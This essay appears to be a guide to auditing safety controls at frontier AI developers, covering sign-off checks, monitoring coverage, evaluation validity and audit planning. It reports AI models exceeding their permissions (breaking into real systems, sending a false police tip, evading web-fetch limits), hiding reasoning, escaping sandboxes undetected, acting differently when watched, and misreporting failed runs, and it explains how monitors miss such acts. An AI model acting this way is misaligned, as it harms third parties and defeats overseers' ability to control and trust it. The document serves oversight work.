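To test sign-off, a script can compare the models now running with the approvals on record, much as the bank's script does for its app. Gomez and colleagues suggest also verifying cryptographically that the deployed model is the version the safety team evaluated. Engineers may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes its hash, so the log has to link each deployed version to the original, and the policy has to specify which conversions need new safety tests. The policy also has to define a release, and the definition should cover the first internal use as well as the public launch, because staff may use a powerful model for months before the public can.

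A script can check access to unreleased models by comparing every account that used one with the list of approved accounts and their expiry dates. A pass shows that only approved accounts used the models through the normal route. It doesn't show whether the account owners used them for an approved purpose, or whether anyone copied a model and ran it elsewhere.

Usage monitoring searches people's conversations with a model for signs of misuse. A script can test its coverage by comparing the number of requests the model answered with the number the monitor checked. If, for example, the model answered 10 million requests in a day and the monitor checked 9.94 million, the monitor missed 60,000. Those missed requests are only 0.6 percent of the total, but they could all come from one new product that nobody connected to the monitor. The count of answered requests should come from a source the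 monitoring team doesn't control, such as billing records.

Anthropic had a coverage problem of this kind when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts and missed a set containing the fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. An independent count of evaluation runs that could reach the internet might have revealed the gap sooner.

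Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring about the search's coverage but is weaker evidence of its accuracy. A search that missed a quarter of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 32 percent of the time (0.75^4). All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they may not resemble incidents elsewhere.

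A script can compare safeguard settings with an approved baseline every night. One such setting is the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer about biological weapons. The comparison can show that nobody changed the threshold without permission, but not that the approved threshold is right.

Exemptions from the safeguards should be tested separately. Developers routinely switch off cyber safeguards when they evaluate a model's hacking ability, as Anthropic did in the four incidents. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the environment to the open internet. Disabled safeguards or internet access might be acceptable alone, so a script should flag any environment that has both. The script can check for internet access by trying to load an outside web page, which is better evidence than a setting labeled "offline".

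Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. A script can confirm that the required evaluations ran on the right version before sign-off and that few runs failed, but not whether the evaluations would have detected a dangerous capability if the model had one. Gomez and colleagues would have auditors confirm that the evaluators used rigorous elicitation, meaning that they tried hard to get the model's best performance. No written rule can fully define "rigorous", because someone may always find a better prompt or tool.

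The decision that the remaining risk is acceptable is the least suited to automated testing. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that its models at the time did not pose a significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports a similar assessment of a later model, whose risk Anthropic called low but not negligible. A script can confirm that the right executive signed such an assessment before release, but it cannot confirm that the risk was rated correctly or that this level of risk was acceptable.

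Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing releases with any numerical limits the developer has set, looking for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, and finding cases where the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If there are no such cases, the developer's models may all have been safe, or the framework may have had no influence. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report using written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions, and noted where the evidence was strong or limited. An internal auditor could do the same and also identify what would make each assumption out of date. A script could then monitor those conditions and reopen the release decision when one occurs.

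Controls over sign-off, access, monitoring coverage and safeguard settings suit automated testing because logs can record what people and systems did. It is harder to automate judgments about whether an evaluation is valid or a risk is acceptable, because they depend on what a model might do in situations nobody has seen yet.

### Repeating an evaluation is not auditing it

Running dangerous-capability evaluations every night doesn't test whether they measure the right thing, even though a developer could describe this as continuous auditing.

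Suppose a developer will strengthen its safeguards if a model can complete 30 percent of a type of hacking task. With good tools and prompts the model could complete 40 percent, but the evaluators' weaker setup gets only 25 percent out of it. (These figures are invented.) On 100 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

The evaluators would estimate that the model can complete between 16.5 and 33.5 percent of such tasks. Since this range includes the 30 percent limit, they couldn't be sure whether the model was below it. If they repeated the evaluation with new tasks until they had 900 results, the margin would shrink to 2.8 points and the range would be about 22 to 28 percent. They would then be wrongly confident that the model was below the limit, because repetition reduces errors due to chance but doesn't correct a weak setup.

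Frequent evaluations are still useful to management, for example to detect that an update has made a model better at hacking. The auditor's job is to find out how far the board can rely on them. The auditor could have a specialist from outside the evaluation team attempt a sample of the tasks with better tools and more time. If the score rises from 25 to 40 percent, for example, the original setup was too weak. The auditor should also check whether the evaluators set the limit before they saw the results. Finally, the auditor should read the runs the evaluators discarded, which would reveal errors like the one in Epoch AI's trial, where GPT-6 Astra reported failed runs as a finding.

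Some of this work doesn't require access to the model. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of capability. METR made its recommendations from documents alone. Reviewers working this way can find flaws in an evaluation's design, but they can't establish that the evaluators followed it.

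### When models behave differently under observation

An evaluation is a poor guide to a model that behaves differently in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

To check whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, auditors can change the evidence it has about whether its situation is real. Anthropic edited a transcript from its cybersecurity incidents to give Claude Mythos 5 more reason to think the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a belief that it was in a test can't fully explain its behavior in that case. The same comparison could expose a model that behaves well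 only when it thinks it is in a test, although auditors would need many transcripts to learn how often this happens.

The researchers could make this comparison partly because the model wrote down its reasoning, but written reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

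One of AISI's tests measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best among the models tested. A model that can reason more without writing it down can also leave more out of its written record, including any suspicion that it is being tested.

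AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to do this, the result shows that they can hide part of their reasoning, but not how often they do so in normal use.

In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Because it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, about 16 of every 100 runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that involved the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version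 of the model with its safeguards off.

A monitor's miss rate depends on the model it watches. Suppose auditors planted violations in March and the monitor missed few of them. By September, a new model might get past the same monitor far more often, even if nobody had changed the monitor's code. Auditors should therefore repeat the test for each new model, using violations that model produces itself, because violations copied from an older model may be too easy to detect.

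AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier model to check another's actions and written reasoning. As the reasoning becomes less informative, records of a model's actions, such as the files it changed and the websites it contacted, matter more to an auditor.

### What researchers have proposed and built

Minkkinen and colleagues define continuous auditing of AI as an electronic system that helps auditors by automatically checking an AI system, in nearly real time, against relevant norms and standards. This requires standards clear enough for a computer to apply and evidence that is available. The four questions are meant to establish whether a control meets both conditions.

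Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, begin with the evidence. They define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence to answer specific questions about an AI system. They propose an infrastructure for this that works in four steps:

1. The auditors describe the AI system and their goal, then choose their questions from a collection that draws on past incidents and known risks.
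2. They identify the records that could answer those questions and arrange to collect them in a common format, because the parts of an AI system often keep incompatible records.
3. The infrastructure collects the records automatically while the AI system runs.
4. The auditors search the records, using either ready-made queries or their own, and report the results.

The proposal grew out of two projects. In one, a government agency used machine learning to extract details such as the operator and the applicable law from environmental permits. Staff could ask whether a particular run had succeeded, or how the software's average confidence in each type of detail had changed over time. In the other, small health companies stored users' data on a shared platform. Auditors could ask whether the platform had checked users' consent when it collected data, and which software libraries a study had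 used.

An auditor can use a log to confirm whether the consent check ran. The confidence scores are less useful for judging accuracy, because software can give a wrong answer a high score. The permit system also recorded users' corrections, which are better evidence of accuracy as long as users notice the mistakes.

Neither paper has shown that continuous auditing makes AI systems safer. Minkkinen and colleagues reviewed existing tools and found that few were directly suitable, but they did not run a system at a company. Waltersdorfer and colleagues built a prototype called AuditBox, but it implements only part of their design, and they left a full evaluation to future work. They also warn that the choice of projects and their own role in them may have biased their findings. An AI developer could use their method of starting with a specific question and then finding the record needed to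 answer it, but it should run its own trial before promising the board any results.

### Testing the approach on a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

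Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it.

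Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover it. If so, at most about 19 of the 81 days passed between the discovery and the call to the police, and better detection would have saved far more time than faster notification.

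The task seems to have lacked a precise rule. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, the company believes it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Without such limits, a script could not have distinguished a forbidden form from a permitted one. Anthropic eventually found the submission, so some record of it must have existed.

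Anthropic left out some details to protect the organizations involved, so what would have shortened the delay is a matter of inference. Four tests seem likely to have helped:

- **Data sent to unapproved sites.** A tool can log each time a model sends data to a website instead of just reading it. A nightly comparison with a list of approved sites would probably have flagged the tip by July 19. It would also flag harmless actions such as searches. If it produced 40 flags a day and each took two minutes to review (both invented figures), the work would take 80 minutes.
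- **Sensitive destinations.** An alert for police, court and health sites would put the most serious flags first. It would need a list of actual sites, because a rule that looked only for addresses ending in .gov would have missed PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.
- **Final destinations.** The log should record the address a model actually reached as well as the one it requested. This would reveal the use of link shorteners to get around limits.
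- **New evaluations with internet access.** A reviewer could check the targets and permitted actions before the first run. This is the only one of the four that might have prevented the tip.

Tests designed for more serious incidents might have missed a false tip that a model submitted through a web form. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But a model that fills out a form during a task that allows web browsing does none of the things the classifier looks for. A search of old transcripts for break-ins could also easily miss a false tip.

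Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic adopted a stricter control after it found these cases by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. An auditor can easily test this rule by trying to reach an outside page from every evaluation environment each night. But the ban can't last if developers need to know how a model behaves online, and it doesn't cover use by customers, who give models ambiguous tasks every day.

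AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. Auditors at a developer that takes similar steps could plant a harmless form on a dummy website and measure how long the monitoring team takes to notice that a model has submitted it.

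Late detection also depends on how long the developer keeps its logs. Gomez and colleagues include an invented audit finding in which a developer deleted key conversation data under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged sessions longer, for example 90 days. That would have just covered the 81 days in the Philadelphia case, but only if someone had flagged the session. A developer could keep a short record of every outside contact, with the time, model, task and destination, for a year or more, even if it deletes the full transcripts sooner.

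### The security cost of auditors' access

Under the profession's standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the information they need. At an AI developer, that could include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), successful attacks on safeguards and users' private conversations. Someone who stole an auditor's password could steal all of these, and stolen weights would let a criminal or a foreign government use the model without the developer's controls. Even documents explaining how a safeguard works could help an attacker get around it.

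Gomez and colleagues observe that without interviews, incident records and similar evidence, auditors can assess a control's design but not whether it works in practice. They describe several ways to give auditors enough access without giving everyone full access.

Tiered access gives each auditor only what their work requires. General auditors can read policies, governance documents, and staff and finance records through the company's normal systems. Only technical specialists can examine model weights, dangerous-capability evaluations or the results of attacks on safeguards. This limits the damage if someone steals a general auditor's password, but it makes the specialists' accounts more attractive targets. Tiered access also leaves fewer people able to check the specialists' work.

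A clean room lets specialists examine sensitive material without taking it away. They work on a separate network and can reach only approved models. The system logs everything they do and disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt model weights, they may have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. Clean-room access is safer than normal access but slower, and auditors may not be able to use their own software.

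Time-limited access ends on a set date, and a developer can also limit the number of queries. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, had this kind of access to the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. If four auditors each need sensitive data for two ten-day engagements a year, standing access would total 4 × 365 = 1,460 account-days, while time-limited access would total 80, about 95 percent less. However, a query limit can slow the work. At 50 queries a day, an auditor would need six days to run the 299 cases that can rule out a miss rate of 1 percent.

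The developer can mostly reconcile time limits on access with nightly testing by giving the test script standing access and people temporary access. The script can test sign-off, access, monitoring coverage and safeguard settings using hashes, account names, times, counts and settings, without access to the model weights or the text of any conversation. When it flags an exception, an auditor can get access to the relevant transcript for a few days.

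The same approach would work for form submissions. The script could flag a submission to the police site from the address alone, and an auditor would open only that transcript to see what Claude had written. The script's account still needs protection, since an attacker could use a list of who has access to unreleased models to choose targets.

Auditing a dangerous-capability evaluation or a decision to accept risk requires more sensitive evidence, including full transcripts and internal arguments. These audits happen less often and have a clear end, so clean rooms and time limits suit them. If the developer brings in outside specialists, it can restrict the most sensitive material to its own auditors and let the outsiders work from verified answers. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes Anthropic's pilot partnership with METR and research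 groups at Stanford and Oxford to study how people use its models. Research partners chosen by a company are not auditors, however, and they don't report to its board.

Access controls can also weaken an audit. If the evaluation team runs the clean room, it can see which transcripts the auditors open and prepare explanations in advance. The developer should have security staff outside the audited team approve access and keep the logs. If the developer refuses access to something the auditors need, they can offer only limited assurance. They should tell the board what they could not examine and how that affects their conclusion.

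## Planning a year of audit work at an AI developer

Scripts can check sign-off, access and settings every night, but most audit work at an AI developer still needs people. When planning the auditors' year, a chief audit executive should start with the dates on which regulators, the board or the public will expect an answer about safety.

### Dates set by law and by promise

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and report serious incidents quickly. In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 of the code covers the assurance role. Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit for this role, and the code gives a chief audit executive as one example of who could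 hold it. The code sets deadlines in other commitments.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

| Recurring duty | Source | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Review the safety framework | SB 53 and RAISE Act (law); EU code (voluntary) | At least yearly |
| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | SB 53 (law) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
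| Report a serious incident | SB 53 (law) | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Report a serious incident | RAISE Act (law) | 72 hours |
| Report a serious incident | EU code (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Update the report on the most capable model | EU code (voluntary) | At least every six months |
| Publish a risk report | Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | Every three to six months |
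| Publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks | Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | Within 30 days of deciding that it does |
| Update the board on reports of possible noncompliance | Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | Quarterly |
| Commission an outside review of procedures | Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | About yearly |

New York has already amended the RAISE Act once, so the developer's lawyers should confirm every legal interval before the board approves the plan.

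The legal requirements and voluntary promises in the table overlap somewhat. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so a promise in that document is partly binding. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and keeps the *Responsible Scaling Policy* for the risks it considers most severe. Its auditors would need to know which document contains a given promise, because breaking one in the compliance framework could lead to a fine, while breaking one in the policy could embarrass the company.

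Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next one is due between November 2026 and February 2027, and there should be two to four in 2027. Each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and then share it with the board. An audit of the evidence behind a risk report is most useful before that approval, so auditors need to finish fieldwork several weeks before publication.

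Outside review adds another date to the audit plan. Anthropic must commission a review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable once it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has said it meets that threshold. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly.

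### What developers disclose about internal audit

Schuett and Gomez and colleagues found hardly any public sign of internal audit at the leading developers, but the developers may still have internal auditors. A private company has no general duty to disclose them, and a developer inside a large listed group, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet, may be covered by the parent company's auditors. An outsider could not tell whether those auditors examine model safety or only spending and accounts.

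Anthropic became a listed company in November. It applied to list on Nasdaq, according to its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nasdaq requires an audit committee of independent directors but, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require an internal audit function. Nasdaq proposed such a requirement in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors but not from the audit committee rule.

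US law also requires management at a listed company to assess controls over financial reporting every year, normally starting with its second annual report. Many newly listed companies hire internal auditors for this work. Auditors hired to test revenue and payroll would give Anthropic's board no assurance about the company's dangerous-capability evaluations unless the audit plan also covered those evaluations.

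Anthropic has described other checks that do some of the work of an internal audit. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that a safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee model safety and security. Under the policy, Anthropic also reviews its own compliance "regularly", but the policy does not specify how often or who does the review. The yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its judgments about risk were right. An internal audit function could examine those judgments and report on them to the board.

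### A plan for eight auditors

Suppose an AI developer has eight internal auditors, each with 200 working days in 2027, or 1,600 days in all. (The developer, its staff and every figure and date in its plan are invented.) The chief audit executive divides the days into four blocks:

- 640 days for seven scheduled engagements, an average of about 91 each
- 400 days for continuous tests
- 320 days for eight rapid reviews of 40 days each
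- 240 days for planning, follow-up and training

The seven engagements follow the developer's calendar. It expects to release its next flagship model on June 30.

| Engagement | Days | Months | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 80 | January–February | The RAISE Act has just taken effect |
| Release decisions and overrides | 80 | March–April | Managers can fix problems before the June release |
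| Validity of dangerous-capability evaluations | 100 | May–June | The board will have a conclusion before the release |
| AI agents' access inside the company | 100 | July–August | Engineers start using the new model for research |
| Protection of model weights | 100 | August–September | A new data center opens in July |
| Usage monitoring and response to alerts | 90 | September–October | Customers will have used the new model for three months |
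| Compliance with the safety framework | 90 | November–December | The yearly review of the framework is due in January |

The four continuous tests cover sign-off, access to unreleased models, monitoring coverage and safeguard settings, and together take the equivalent of two full-time auditors. Each test needs 60 days of maintenance a year, or 240 in total. Planting violations whenever a new model arrives takes another 80 days, which leaves 80 eight-hour days for investigating exceptions. At 15 minutes each, that is enough time for 2,560 exceptions a year, or about seven a day. If the tests produced 14 a day, the auditors would have to fix the tests or take another 80 days from other work.

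The plan reserves eight rapid reviews a year for releases and incidents. A developer that released flagship models as often as Anthropic did in 2026, every 33 days, would have 11 releases a year, too many to review them all. The chief audit executive therefore keeps four reviews for incidents and four for models that are significantly more capable than the last. Other releases get only the nightly tests.

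In the last block, monthly revisions of the plan take 60 days, at five days each. Checking whether managers have fixed earlier findings takes 100 days, and training takes 80, or two weeks per auditor. Training is worth keeping even in a busy year, when it looks like the easiest item to cut, because only three of the eight auditors can judge a dangerous-capability evaluation, and that number won't rise next year without it.

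### A release moves and an incident occurs

On April 19, management moves the release forward six weeks, from June 30 to May 19. The audit of the evaluations was due to start in May and end just before the release. The three qualified auditors start the next morning instead. They have 20 working days until May 17, the last day a report could influence the release, so together they can do 60 of the 100 days of work the audit needs. They examine the tests for cyber and biological risks first and leave the tests of autonomous behavior until after the release. Splitting the audit adds 20 days of work because they have to repeat some checks on the final version of the model.

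On May 6, an AI agent sends customer records to an outside website from a test environment that should have had no internet access. Two other auditors draw on the reserve to begin a rapid review. Managers and lawyers decide whether the incident is reportable and to whom, since New York's 72-hour limit may already be running. The auditors check only that someone made that decision in time and wrote down the reasons.

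Within a week, the auditors learn that engineers copied the faulty setting from a template that dozens of other environments also use. Auditing all of them would take another 90 days. The plan is now 110 days short, and the chief audit executive proposes these changes:

| Engagement | Days before | Days after | What the board loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 100 | 120 | Assurance, before the release, about the tests of autonomous behavior |
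| Test environments (new) | 0 | 90 | Nothing |
| Usage monitoring and response to alerts | 90 | 0 | Assurance that the monitor detects misuse and that staff act on its alerts |
| Compliance with the safety framework | 90 | 70 | Internal audit's own check of some procedures that outside reviewers also test |

Dropping any engagement leaves a gap. The executive keeps the audit of model weights because nobody can undo a theft, and keeps the audit of AI agents' access because an agent caused the incident. The audit of usage monitoring is the least harmful one to drop, because the nightly test will still check whether the monitor covers every request.

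The executive and the board agreed in January that the executive could change the order of engagements and move up to 40 days between them, but that dropping an engagement would count as a significant change. The executive could therefore bring the evaluation audit forward on April 19 and simply inform the chair of the audit committee. The May proposal needs the board's approval, so the executive sends it to the directors on May 13, and they vote on a call the next day instead of waiting for their June meeting. Management can comment on the proposal but has no vote in its own right.

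The directors also have an alternative. At $2,000 a day, outside specialists could do the usage-monitoring audit for $180,000. If the board declines to pay, it has accepted the gap knowingly, and the minutes should show that. Either way, the directors need a plain statement of what they no longer know. Before the release, it might read:

> Internal audit has examined the cyber and biological tests behind the May 19 release but not the tests of autonomous behavior, which it expects to report on by June 25. It will not audit usage monitoring in 2027. Nightly tests will show whether the monitor covers every request, but the board has no assurance that the monitor detects misuse or that staff act on its alerts.

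A list of completed and postponed audits would contain the same facts, but a director could easily read "postponed" as a scheduling detail.

### Relying on outside reviewers

Internal auditors can save time by using work that outsiders have already done, provided they know how much it proves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

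AAL-1 describes the best outside assessments done today, which examine a particular system over a limited period and rely heavily on what the company tells the assessors. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

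AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. Auditors at these levels would take even less for granted and examine all the relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, they would verify the company's claims continuously and could rule out any deception large enough to matter. A nightly script that reads the developer's logs is continuous, but it falls far short of AAL-4 because the developer could supply false logs.

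The levels apply to third parties, so an internal audit function cannot award itself one, but it can use them to decide how far to trust an outside report. An AAL-1 report on one model's hacking ability could replace some of the hypothetical developer's own tests of how that ability was evaluated. It could not replace the audit of release decisions, which concerns the company rather than the model. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it expires. Before relying on a report, the internal auditors should therefore check which version of the model it covers and what has changed since.

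Auditors should also find out who chose the outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requires its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, to approve the choice. These safeguards make the reviews of its risk reports better evidence than a report from a consultant the evaluation team hired.

According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators probably know more about the models than most internal auditors do, but the auditors are better placed to find out what management did with the evaluators' advice. They could log every recommendation and check each quarter which ones managers had carried out, rejected or forgotten,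 which takes little time and no expertise in AI. The chief audit executive should agree in advance that the audit committee will receive the evaluators' full reports, not management's summary of them.

### Amodei's proposals and the waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require such access everywhere. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for US legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

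1. Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would host embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement.
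5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Congress has not passed any of this, and one political scientist told Stanton to expect a presidential veto. If the first principle became law, the main dates in an audit plan would follow training runs and internal deployments instead of quarters, and a developer would need a larger reserve for rapid reviews.

The speed limit could be a waiting period. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), which attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

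*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. The estimates depend on the forecasting model, but the reason the delay is small would hold in many others.

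The length of the wait determines what auditors can examine before the new model starts to change the company's research. A rapid review of six to eight weeks fits into 60 days, and a three-month engagement roughly fits into 90. A 14-day wait has ten working days, so two auditors would have 20 person-days, half of what the invented plan allows for a rapid review. They could confirm that the required evaluations ran on the right version and that access was restricted, but not judge whether the evaluations were any good.

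Auditors could test the waiting period as a control. A script could list every account that used the new model in its first 14 days. Checking whether those uses followed the rule would be harder, because Anthropic bars the model only from research aimed at improving future models. An engineer who uses it to find bugs in the training software might call that security work. The developer would have to define the permitted uses before the wait begins, and the auditors could then read a sample of sessions for each use.

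### Objections and replies

One objection to audits is that they take time from the people who keep the models safe, and Anthropic's history supports it. The company's policy once called for a comprehensive assessment of its models after every three months of improvements. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. These were evaluations, not audits, but mostly the same people would have to answer auditors' questions.

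Auditors can answer this objection by limiting what they ask for. Suppose the invented developer's auditors work in two-week sprints and take at most six hours of staff time in each. Seven engagements of four sprints would take up to 168 hours, and eight rapid reviews at 20 hours each would take another 160. The total of 328 hours is 41 working days a year for the whole company. Six of the seven engagements also concern systems or governance, which Gomez and colleagues rate as less disruptive to audit than models. But nobody seems to have measured the burden at a real developer, and the ratings are judgments, so the objection has better evidence than this answer. The auditors should record the staff hours they use and report them to the board.

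*Too few people have the skills.* The developers are competing for the same specialists. Constantin reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, after moving dozens earlier. An audit function that needs a few of the same people has to offer them work they may find less interesting. In the invented plan, the shortage of specialists determined what the board knew on May 19, because five more generalist auditors would not have finished the evaluation audit in time.

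Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an internal chief audit executive with outside specialists. They also point out that ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work on access, logging and monitoring, and that governance audits need few technical tools. The second point is stronger because auditors in other industries already test such controls. Outside specialists will not fill the whole gap, since Brundage and colleagues list the need to expand audit capacity quickly among their field's most urgent problems. A developer that starts an audit function now should probably begin with systems and governance audits and take on evaluations as it trains people.

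Management will put pressure on the auditors, and the company's structure determines how much the board can protect them. At Anthropic, the president chairs the board and the chief executive sits on it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on the other directors and on most shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Auditors would want to know which directors would support them if their findings displeased the founders.

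The usual defense is that only the independent audit committee can hire the chief audit executive, set their pay and dismiss them. The executive should also meet the committee regularly without management present. Barr-Pulliam's experiment suggests that the structure of an audit function can affect auditors' candor, but there is no comparable evidence from a developer whose founders hold this much control.

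*A finding may arrive in time and still change nothing.* This is the most serious of the four because better planning would not solve it. Suppose the invented developer's auditors report on May 17 that the biological tests were too weak. They cannot stop the release, nor should they be able to, because they would lose their independence if they had a veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A risk report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

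Sharma proposes that boards decide in advance who can pause a release, how the company would pay for the pause, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record their name and reasons before the release. Sharma also suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before each launch. The board could include internal audit in this plan by deciding that a serious open audit finding pauses a release automatically, unless a named executive overrides it in writing and the directors see the override before the release.

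Some evidence suggests that an AI developer can tolerate delays. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", given that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But management chose both delays, so they do not show that a board would impose one on an unwilling chief executive because of an audit finding. No AI developer seems to have reported such a case.
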